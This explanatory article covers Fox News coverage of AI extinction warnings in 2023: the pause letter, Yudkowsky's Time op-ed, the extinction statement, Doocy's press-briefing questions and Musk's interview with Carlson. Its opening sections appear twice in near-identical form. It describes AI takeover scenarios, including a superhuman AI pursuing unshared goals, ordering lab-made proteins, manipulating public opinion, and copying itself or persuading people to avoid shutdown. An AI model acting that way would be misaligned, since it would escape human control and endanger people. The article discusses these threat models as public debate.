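# Fox News and AI extinction warnings in 2023: Doocy's White House questions, Musk on Tucker Carlson, and the extinction statement

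## The AI warnings of spring 2023 and the network that carried them

An extinction warning is a public claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause the death of all or nearly all humans. For years such claims circulated mainly among a small number of researchers and philosophers. In the spring of 2023 they reached the audience of Fox News, the most-watched cable news channel in the United States. Peter Doocy, Fox's White House correspondent, asked the president's press secretary about one of them. Elon Musk discussed the danger with the host Tucker Carlson in prime time. At the end of May, the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. Three documents lie behind these episodes: an open letter, a magazine article and the statement itself. They differ in what they claim, and even more in what they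 ask for.

### Why AI was suddenly news

The immediate cause of the warnings was the release of two OpenAI products. The chatbot ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later. This made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to an analysts' study cited in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model. OpenAI said it earned top-level scores on standardised tests, including the bar exam, though *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) noted that some key limitations remained.

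### The pause letter

On 29 March 2023, fifteen days after GPT-4 appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter calling for a halt to giant AI experiments. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the "pause letter", is dated 22 March, but *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, dates the signing to 29 March. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories that day, and by 5 May there were 27,565.

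The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the computing-heavy process that produces a model, before anyone uses it. Work on existing systems could continue. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If the laboratories did not agree to one quickly, governments should impose it. During the pause, developers and outside experts should write shared safety protocols, with independent audits, strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

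The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total amount of computation in a training run to estimate in advance whether a system would be more powerful than GPT-4, and applying the pause to runs above a threshold. The institute also conceded that the work it had in mind would take longer than six months. The pause was meant to get rival companies talking and to give politicians a reason to act.

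The concerns in the letter range from machine-made propaganda and job losses to "loss of control of our civilization", but the word "extinction" does not appear. The closest it comes to an extinction warning is the question of whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A person could sign it out of concern about any one of these.

The letter's signatories included Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Musk, who featured most prominently in much of the coverage. According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, and the other signatories, including Musk, saw it only when asked to sign. Someone shared the letter on social media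 before the embargo ended, and people maliciously added the names of others who had never agreed to sign, so the organisers had to tighten their checks.

### The Time op-ed

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and had spent about twenty years trying to persuade the AI industry that it was building something lethal. His reply appeared in Time on 29 March, the day of the letter's release, under the headline "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He had declined to sign the letter, although MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, signed it.

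The letter was about AI that competes with humans. Yudkowsky was concerned with the next stage, superhuman AI, a hypothetical system that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. Developers build a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous array of numbers until the outputs look right, rather than by writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. It may be possible in principle to make such a system care about human beings, or about conscious life in general, but in Yudkowsky's view nobody knows how. He therefore thinks current methods will probably produce a very capable system that does not share human purposes.

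Such a system would not need to hate people to kill them, Yudkowsky argued in the op-ed, because it could simply use the atoms in their bodies for something else. He thought people would be unable to stop it, and likened the contest to the eleventh century trying to fight the twenty-first. He also argued that an AI would not have to stay inside its computers. Laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email them, and a sufficiently clever system could use them to build biological or molecular machinery of its own. He concluded that if anyone builds superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the expected result is that everyone on Earth will die.

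Yudkowsky argued in his Time op-ed that a six-month pause was far too short. More than sixty years had passed between the first serious study of artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of "not killing literally everyone", could easily take half as long. Researchers would also have to succeed at the first attempt. Engineers in most fields can learn from their failures, but here, he wrote, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead". He added that if the field were held to the standards of an ordinary road bridge, it "would be shut down tomorrow".

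The comparison with sixty years is loose, since the time it took to build something is little guide to the time needed to make it safe. Yudkowsky's argument depends much more on his point about the first attempt. If weaker systems misbehave first, in ways that people survive and can study, developers can learn from those mistakes, and the case for a total halt becomes a case for caution and testing. His answer has to be that good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence about a system strong enough to defeat humanity. In a short magazine article he could only assert most of this, and readers new to the subject had little basis for judging the probabilities. That matters because his proposals make sense only if extinction is likely, so a reader who puts the chance at 1 per cent will judge them very differently from one who thinks it nearly certain.

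Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. He briefly considered an exception for systems that work only on biology, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters. If the United States went first, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage.

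The Time op-ed drew the fiercest reaction for its proposal to enforce the ban against countries that stayed outside it. If intelligence showed such a country building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium. He added that diplomats should rank preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk" of such an exchange to hold back large training runs.

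These sentences describe states enforcing an international agreement by force as a last resort, even if the violator has nuclear weapons. That is an extraordinary thing to ask of any government, and readers can reject it without misrepresenting it. Critics ran the sentences together into a call to use nuclear weapons or a call for violence by private citizens, but the op-ed contains neither. When Doocy raised the op-ed in the White House briefing room, he used its prediction of death and left out the airstrikes.

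## The AI warnings of spring 2023 and the network that carried them

An extinction warning is a public claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause the death of all or nearly all humans. For years such claims circulated mainly among a small number of researchers and philosophers. In the spring of 2023 they reached the audience of Fox News, the most-watched cable news channel in the United States. Peter Doocy, Fox's White House correspondent, asked the president's press secretary about one of them. Elon Musk discussed the dangers of AI with the Fox host Tucker Carlson. At the end of May, the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The background to these episodes consists of an open letter, a magazine article and the statement itself, which differ in their claims and even more in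 their demands.

### Why AI was suddenly news

The immediate cause of the warnings was two OpenAI products. The chatbot ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later. That made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to an analysts' study reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on Tuesday 14 March 2023. The company said it earned top-level scores on standardised tests, including the bar exam, though Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, noted that some key limitations remained.

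### The pause letter

Fifteen days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for a halt in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the "pause letter". The letter is dated 22 March but was released publicly a week later. Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others signed it on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories that day, and by 5 May there were 27,565.

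The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the computing-heavy process that produces a model before the public uses it. Other research could continue. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, governments should impose it. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which would be independently audited and strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

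In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested using the total amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for whether a system would be more powerful than GPT-4, with the pause applying above a set threshold. It conceded that the work it had in mind would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would get rival companies to coordinate and help build the political will to do the rest.

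The letter's concerns range from machine-made propaganda and job losses to "loss of control of our civilization". It does not use the word "extinction", and the closest it comes to an extinction warning is a question about building minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A person could sign out of concern about any one of these.

The letter's signatories included Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Musk, who ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter. According to the Future of Life Institute, its own staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, and the other signatories, including Musk, learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. Someone shared the letter on social media before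 the embargo ended, and people maliciously added false names, so the organisers had to tighten their checks.

### The Time op-ed

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and had spent about twenty years trying to get the AI industry to take the danger seriously. Time published his reply on 29 March, the day the letter came out, under the headline "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He had declined to sign the letter, although MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, signed it.

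The letter was about AI that competes with humans, while Yudkowsky was concerned with what would come next, a hypothetical superhuman AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. Developers build a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous array of numbers until the outputs look right, rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system is aiming at. It may be possible in principle to make such a system care about human beings, or about conscious life in general, but Yudkowsky believed that nobody knows how. He therefore thought current methods would likely produce a very capable system that does not share human purposes.

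Yudkowsky argued that such a system could kill people without hating them, because it could use the atoms in their bodies for something else. He thought people would be unable to stop it, and likened the contest to the eleventh century trying to fight the twenty-first. He also argued that an AI would not stay inside its computers. Laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email them, and a sufficiently clever system could use these laboratories to build biological or molecular machinery. He concluded that if anyone builds superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the expected result is that everyone on Earth will die.

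Yudkowsky argued in Time that a six-month pause would be too short. More than sixty years passed between the first study of artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of "not killing literally everyone", could very reasonably take at least half as long. That would be at least thirty years, or sixty times the length of the proposed pause. He also argued that researchers would have to succeed at the first attempt. In most fields people learn from their failures, but here, he wrote, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead". He argued that the field would close the next day if anyone held it even to the standards of an ordinary road bridge.

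The comparison with sixty years is loose, since the time it took to build something is a poor guide to the time needed to make it safe. The point about the first attempt matters much more to the argument. If weaker systems misbehave first, in ways that people survive and can study, then developers can learn from mistakes, and the case for a total halt becomes a case for caution and testing. Yudkowsky's position requires that good behaviour in a weak system be poor evidence about how a system strong enough to overpower humanity would behave. A magazine article left little room to defend this, and readers new to the subject had little basis for judging the probabilities. That matters because the proposals make sense only if the probability of extinction is high, and someone who puts it at 1 per cent will judge them quite differently from someone who puts it near certainty.

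Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips on which companies train AI, and track every such chip sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. He considered an exception for systems that work only on biology, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters. If the United States went first, China would need to see that the aim was not to gain an advantage.

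A ban of this kind needs enforcement against countries that stay outside it, and the Time op-ed's proposal for doing this provoked the loudest objections. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed such a country building a GPU cluster, participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He added that diplomats should rank preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk" of such an exchange if that was necessary to hold back large training runs.

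In these sentences, Yudkowsky described states using force to uphold an international agreement, even if a violator has nuclear weapons. Some critics described this as a call to use nuclear weapons or a call for violence in general, but he proposed neither. His proposal is still an extraordinary thing to ask of any government, and a reader can reject it without misrepresenting it. Doocy soon asked about the op-ed at a White House briefing.

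### The extinction statement

The third document was a single sentence that avoided such policy questions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on Tuesday 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the extinction statement, Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio signed again, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him and had just left Google to speak more freely. The third winner, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged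 that no leaders from Meta had.

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* to one sentence. In a short preface, the organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to open up discussion and show experts who had such concerns how many others shared them. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. A single sentence could unite people who disagreed about how the danger might arise and what to do about it.

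This worked. The chief executives of the leading laboratories signed the statement, whereas few people at those laboratories had signed the pause letter, which would have interrupted their work. But the statement committed them to nothing in particular, and it contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about. Roose observed that researchers sometimes stopped short of explaining how it would happen, and reported the view of sceptics that AI was still too immature to threaten humanity and that biased or incorrect answers were the more pressing problem. By September 2026 staff at a leading laboratory were making the claim much more bluntly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to warn that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment-science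 lead, agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years, while critics accused such companies of hyping their products.

### Fox News in 2023

Fox News had the largest audience in American cable news when the first of these warnings appeared. In the first quarter of 2023, it drew more viewers than its two main rivals, MSNBC and CNN, combined (Adweek, 2023). The figures below are averages from Nielsen, which measures American television audiences, so the number of people who saw at least part of an evening's broadcasts was higher.

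| Average viewers, 2023 | Fox News | MSNBC | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime time, January–March | 2,088,000 | 1,110,000 | 568,000 |
| Whole day, January–March | 1,364,000 | 703,000 | 478,000 |
| Prime time, May | 1,420,000 | 1,160,000 | 416,000 |
| Prime time, full year | 1,890,000 | 1,210,000 | 582,000 |

Carlson left Fox in late April, and the channel lost 32 per cent of its prime-time audience in May, according to MediaPost's *Fox News Plummets 32% In May, Still Dominates News Networks*. The extinction statement therefore came out when Fox was reaching far fewer people than it had at the time of the pause letter. Over the whole year, prime-time viewing fell 20 per cent from 2022, according to Adweek. In the first quarter, only about one in eight prime-time viewers were between 25 and 54, the age group that matters most to advertisers.

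Fox divides its staff into a news side, with reporters such as Doocy and anchors such as Bret Baier, and an opinion side, with commentators such as Carlson. Michigan Public's *The loneliness of Fox News' Bret Baier* (2023) recounts that Baier, under oath, compared this separation to the one between a newspaper's news and editorial sections. The opinion side drew larger audiences and drove the profits. In Adweek's (2023) first-quarter programme rankings, *The Five*, a panel talk show, averaged 3.26 million viewers and *Tucker Carlson Tonight* 3.25 million. Baier's *Special Report*, the leading news programme, averaged 2.35 million, and the morning programme *America's Newsroom* 1.65 million.

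The two sides were less separate than the newspaper comparison implies. Baier gave his testimony in a lawsuit by Dominion Voting Systems, a voting-machine company that accused Fox of defaming it after the 2020 election. *Records released in Fox defamation suit show pressures on network's journalists* (Bauder, 2023) describes what the court papers revealed. Carlson and two other hosts mocked the news division in private messages. Kristin Fisher, then a Fox reporter, testified that after she covered a news conference by Donald Trump's lawyer, her superiors told her to do a better job of "respecting our audience". The historian Nicole Hemmer told Bauder that Fox had in many ways come to follow its viewers rather than set the agenda. These disputes concerned Trump and the election, on which viewers already had strong views, so they are weaker evidence about how Fox would treat a subject as new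 to most of its audience as AI extinction.

The website had a much wider reach than any single programme. It averaged about 101 million visitors a month in the first quarter, compared with 127 million for CNN's site and 84 million for that of the *New York Times*, according to figures from the research firm Comscore that Fox News (2023) publicised in a press release. Visitors spent 8.8 billion minutes on Fox's site over the three months and 6.2 billion on CNN's. A visitor may have read only one article, on any subject, so these totals are not directly comparable with Nielsen's averages.

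## Peter Doocy's questions at the White House, March and May 2023

On the afternoon of Thursday 30 March 2023, the day after the pause letter and the *Time* op-ed came out, President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, took questions at the White House for just under an hour. Most were about grave matters, including Russia's detention of the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Evan Gershkovich on espionage charges and a school shooting in Nashville that week in which three nine-year-olds had died. Late in the session, a reporter asked whether Biden would go to a baseball game that season, conceding that it was not a life-or-death question. Jean-Pierre laughed and agreed, then called on Doocy.

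### The exchange of 30 March

Doocy began with the pause letter. He said a thousand of "the world's smartest people" saw profound risks to society and humanity and wanted the government to regulate AI, and he asked whether it would. He did not mention the pause, the letter's main request. According to the official White House transcript, Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had already addressed a number of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October. She said officials were also working through a "comprehensive process" to give the federal government a single approach to AI's risks and opportunities, but she had nothing to announce.

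Doocy then turned to the op-ed. He told Jean-Pierre that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was saying that without an indefinite pause on AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she would agree "that does not sound good". Jean-Pierre laughed along with the room and told him that his delivery was "quite something".

"It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. This was his best question, because he was asking whether the claim was true. The White House stenographer marked no laughter after it. Jean-Pierre did not say whether the claim was true. She returned to the blueprint and the process, and said that officials had seen the letter and understood its concerns, though the prediction Doocy had just quoted came from the op-ed.

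Finally, Doocy asked whether Biden was worried that AI "could become self-aware". Jean-Pierre said the administration was taking the subject very seriously and that she did not want to get ahead of its findings. She added that Doocy had laid out the risks "in a very dramatic way". Doocy asked whether anything was more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying, and the room laughed again. Jean-Pierre thanked him "for the drama" and moved on. The next reporter returned to Gershkovich and apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

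Jean-Pierre used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times in these few minutes, and the official transcript marks laughter four times. It is less clear what the reporters found funny, because the transcripts differ. In the official one, the first laugh follows Doocy's dry understatement that the prediction did not sound good, and the other three accompany the banter about drama. The transcript in Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* adds a burst of laughter straight after the prediction itself. In that version the reporters were laughing at the claim as well as the jokes, which is much worse if the claim deserves a hearing.

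The briefing took place on Thursday, but Mediaite and The Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* also dated it to Friday. Jean-Pierre ended the briefing by wishing everyone a great weekend, which may explain the mistake.

### What the Blueprint covered

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. Fox News listed its five principles in its report on the briefing: safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. The Blueprint says developers should test a system before people depend on it, and the system should not treat anyone worse because of traits such as race or sex. People should have some control over data about them, know when an automated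 system is helping to decide something about them, and why, and be able to turn to a human instead.

These principles protect individuals from systems already in use, such as software that screens job applicants. The right to turn to a human being offers little protection against the superhuman AI that Yudkowsky feared. The principle of safe and effective systems comes closest to his concern, but a company could satisfy it by testing a model before release, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to stop companies from training superhuman models.

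The Blueprint also had little force. Miller (2023) noted in *Biden warns tech execs that they must ‘address the risks to society’* that it set out no specific enforcement actions and was meant as a call for the government to safeguard digital and civil rights. Jean-Pierre could reasonably cite it in reply to Doocy's first question, since some of the letter's concerns were about safety and oversight in general, but it was irrelevant to his question about everyone dying.

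### How close Doocy came to the op-ed

Doocy accurately quoted six words of Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed, but he put them in a sentence of his own in which people die because there is no pause. Yudkowsky had written that everyone's death is "the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI" under anything like current circumstances, which makes building such a system the cause.

Doocy's sentence follows from Yudkowsky's only if, without a pause, somebody will build superhuman AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. Yudkowsky does believe this. Near the end of the op-ed he wrote that "If we go ahead on this everyone will die", which is about as blunt as anything Doocy said, so the paraphrase was not unfair to his position as a whole. But it didn't mention superhuman AI, the part of the argument a newcomer would most need to hear about. Someone who learns only that AI development will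 kill everybody unless it stops may well imagine ChatGPT doing the killing and laugh at the warning.

Doocy did not name Yudkowsky or Time, which made the claim harder for viewers to look up. He also attributed it to a single expert, although Yudkowsky had written that many researchers who had studied the problem shared his expectation. Yudkowsky did not name these researchers or say how many there were, so Doocy may have been right to be cautious.

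Doocy's question about self-awareness moved further from the source. Yudkowsky wrote that none of the danger depends on whether an AI is conscious, so Biden could have answered no and still had reason to worry about extinction. Yudkowsky did discuss self-awareness, but mainly as a moral problem, because nobody can tell whether an AI is aware of itself and developers might one day create and own minds that ought to have rights. He added that developers who cannot tell whether they are making such a mind do not know what they are doing and should stop.

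News outlets encouraged the same confusion. Mediaite wrote of a "robot apocalypse" and The Independent of robots and the end of organised human life, though the op-ed doesn't mention robots. The Independent also attributed the letter to Yudkowsky's institute and reported that Jean-Pierre said a "comprehensive blueprint" had been in place since October. She had said that a process was in place and that the blueprint came out in October. Combining the two statements made it seem that the government already had a plan for the danger Doocy had described.

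### Reactions to the laughter

Fox News's report was more careful than its correspondent's question. It named Yudkowsky, quoted his prediction in full and reported his call for a moratorium, though it left out the airstrikes. It mentioned Jean-Pierre's laugh but not the reporters' laughter. The report focused on government passivity, describing the White House as "largely on the sidelines" while senators of both parties were taking an interest. Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to hold AI to the same standards of ethics and privacy as other activities, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, planned a series of hearings. Neither senator's quoted remarks addressed extinction.

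Fox also asked Jean-Pierre for further comment on whether the White House was concerned about the speed of AI development or wanted federal regulation. She referred the question to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security and foreign policy. The council indicated that it would respond quickly, but more than 24 hours later it had not commented. The delay is weak evidence of indifference, though it fit a story that portrayed the administration as having little to say.

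Some people who already feared extinction were dismayed by the clip. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, a user called jacquesthibs (2023) had posted extracts from the op-ed on the day it appeared, under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Greg Colbourn commented there on 31 March, comparing the briefing to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which politicians and television hosts make light of a comet about to destroy the Earth, and hoping for a better ending. Four minutes later he wrote that things seemed to be going at least a bit better than Yudkowsky had thought a month earlier, so he evidently saw some good in the episode too.

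Another post on the forum, *Widening Overton Window Open Thread*, listed the Fox question beside the letter and the op-ed and invited suggestions on how to use the sudden attention. Its title refers to the range of ideas the public will take seriously. The question became part of the op-ed's reputation, and TIME's later profile *Eliezer Yudkowsky* mentions that the article came up at a White House briefing. The profile also mentions his appearance on a podcast hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas, which gave him a route to a conservative audience outside Fox.

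A commenter in the thread that jacquesthibs started had meanwhile shown the op-ed to four friends who did not work on AI or belong to the movement. Two found it overwrought and complained of missing links in the argument, but all four favoured slowing down or adding safeguards. The friends were not a representative sample of the public, but they had read the whole article in private, while the reporters in the briefing room had heard only six words of it, from a colleague whose delivery was funny.

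The laughter drew objections from an AI optimist as well as from people who shared Yudkowsky's fears. In RealClearBooks' *Open the AI Doors*, a writer with a technical background who covers AI "saw nothing to chuckle at", worrying that overly dire warnings might lead people to pause or halt a technology that could greatly improve their lives. This response takes Yudkowsky more seriously than laughing at him does, since it assumes that his warnings might persuade people.

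Biden met his council of science and technology advisers on Tuesday 4 April. Asked whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be." This was the closest anyone in the administration had come to answering Doocy's "But is it?", although Biden was speaking of danger in general and gave no sign that he had extinction in mind. He told the council that AI could help with disease and climate change but posed potential risks to society, the economy and national security, and that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told Miller that the remarks would probably not change the country's hands-off approach, though he thought the attention was badly needed.

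### The question of 30 May

Eight weeks later, on the day the extinction statement came out, a reporter asked Jean-Pierre about it. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), identifies him only as "Peter", and Rev's transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and Director Shalanda Young* (2023), labels him "Speaker 18". He was probably Doocy, since he exchanged a teasing greeting with Jean-Pierre and began with a barbed question about whether Biden would "ever" hold a campaign event. But the White House press corps included at least one other Peter, and neither transcript gives a surname.

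The Washington Times (2023) reported that Jean-Pierre dodged the campaign question by citing the Hatch Act, which bars executive branch staff from political activity at work. Doocy then turned to "another story". He said a group of experts now held that AI posed an extinction risk "right up there with nuclear war and a pandemic", and asked whether Biden agreed.

This paraphrase was closer than the one in March, though the signatories had compared priorities rather than dangers. They wanted the world to treat the risk from AI as it treats pandemics and nuclear war, which does not require the three to be equally likely. The difference would have misled few listeners.

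Jean-Pierre called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that the country had to mitigate its risks to seize its opportunities. She said that Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had recently hosted some chief executives at the White House to remind them of their responsibility to make products safe before releasing them. She did not use the word "extinction" or say whether the president agreed. The newsletter item *AI will kill us all* (2023) reported her answer as a refusal to say whether he shared the belief.

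She also described the statement as a letter "from Elon Musk and CEOs", which fits the pause letter better, since Musk was its most famous signatory. She had probably confused the two documents, as she had confused the letter and the op-ed in March. It was an easy mistake to make while briefing on the debt ceiling, Ukraine and NATO in the same hour, but it suggests that her office had not yet given the statement much attention.

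Rev's transcript, which separates the speakers, attributes the next line, "It's been months, Karine," to a different reporter, who seems to have been trying to get a question in. In the White House transcript, which doesn't name the speaker, the line looks like a complaint about the government's slowness on AI. Jean-Pierre called on someone else, who asked about Sweden and NATO.

### What changed between the two briefings

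The transcript for 30 May records a laugh from Jean-Pierre when she greeted Doocy, but none during their exchange about AI. A weekly AI newsletter cited as a reason for hope that, unlike in March, no one laughed.

The press corps may have come to take the danger more seriously over two months, but the question was different too. In March, Doocy attributed a prediction that everyone would die to an unnamed expert and followed it with a joke. In May, the reporter attributed a more measured claim to a group of experts, mentioned nuclear war and pandemics, and asked a plain question. The heads of the companies building the technology had signed the statement, which made it awkward to dismiss as an outsider's fantasy. Two briefings are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered.

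Jean-Pierre's position moved much less. She did not say on either occasion whether the administration thought extinction likely, unlikely or absurd, and she announced no policy to prevent it. A press secretary has good reason to avoid such a question, since calling extinction likely would have committed the president to treating it as an emergency, and dismissing it would have set him against some of the most eminent scientists in the field. Her answers are therefore weak evidence of what officials believed in private. Within days John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, was telling reporters that the government took the issue "extremely seriously", which was more than the council had told Fox in March.

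She did change whom she held responsible. In March she had mentioned an unfinished federal process and a blueprint for protecting people's rights. In May she mentioned neither and said companies had a duty to make their products safe before release, as Biden had said in April. That may be sound advice for a chatbot, but it is less useful against the danger in the op-ed, which could arise before a company released anything.

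## Elon Musk's interview with Tucker Carlson

Less than three weeks after Doocy first questioned Jean-Pierre about AI, Fox covered the subject at much greater length on its opinion side, in Carlson's interview with Musk. Carlson broadcast their single conversation in two parts, on Monday 17 and Tuesday 18 April 2023. Fox had recorded it by 13 April, the date given for a photograph of it in the Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). The two men also talked about Twitter, which Musk had bought the previous autumn, but Fox emphasised AI in its promotion. In a press release of 14 April, Fox News (2023) listed AI first among the topics, and the preview clip released the same day was about its dangers.

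### What Musk told Carlson

In that clip, Musk called AI more dangerous than badly designed aircraft or badly made cars because it has the potential for "civilizational destruction". He gave no figure for the probability but called it "non-trivial", "however small one may regard" it.

This is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, because a person could put the chance at one in a hundred and still agree with Musk. Many people might also survive the destruction of civilisation, but Musk evidently had extinction in mind too, since he spoke elsewhere in the interview of AI annihilating humans. A modest probability was enough for his argument because he wanted a regulator rather than a worldwide ban.

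Governments often write safety rules after an accident. Musk thought this might be too late with AI because "the AI may be in control at that point", as National Review quotes him. He said it was "absolutely" possible for AI to take control and make decisions for people, and that things were "definitely" heading that way. These claims are hard to reconcile with a merely non-trivial chance of destruction, unless Musk thought an AI in charge would probably treat people well.

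Musk explained the danger of AI by comparing people with chimpanzees, which are stronger and more agile but less intelligent. According to a Fox report carried by the Observer-Reporter, he asked what would happen when something "vastly smarter than the smartest person" arrived. He called that moment the singularity, as in a black hole, because nobody can tell what lies beyond it.

Musk's proposed agency would study AI, then ask the industry for its views, and then draft rules. He hoped the big companies would accept them "grudgingly", PYMNTS reported. He compared the agency to the existing regulators of food, drugs and aviation, and said he knew from making cars and rockets that "it's not fun to be regulated". The procedure he described is normal for an American agency, but its slowness conflicts with his fear that the rules will arrive too late.

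Asked for specifics about the danger, Musk talked about persuasion. The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity* reports that he described a superintelligent AI that writes very well, keeps learning what convinces people, and manipulates public opinion through Twitter and Facebook. "How would we even know?" he asked. On the second night he raised the same worry about elections. He said people would very likely use AI as a political tool, but asked, if the AI was clever enough, "are they using the tool or is the tool using them?"

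The worry that AI could mislead voters is reasonable, but a viewer would have needed several more steps to understand how a chatbot could end civilisation.

Musk and Carlson also discussed destroying data centres, an idea Yudkowsky had raised in his *Time* op-ed. In *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight*, Halon (2023) attributed it only to "pundits and others". Musk said he was not suggesting that anyone blow up data centres "right now". He thought the government might want a plan for cutting their power if software commands stopped working, for instance because administrators' passwords no longer worked. Cutting the power would help against a system acting harmfully in one known building, but it would do little against an AI that had copied itself elsewhere or used the persuasive ability Musk feared to talk people into leaving the power on.

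### OpenAI and the quarrel with Larry Page

Musk traced OpenAI's founding to the end of his friendship with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2023), he told Carlson that he used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto and talk to him late into the night about AI safety. Musk came to believe that Page was not taking the subject seriously enough and wanted a "digital god" as soon as possible.

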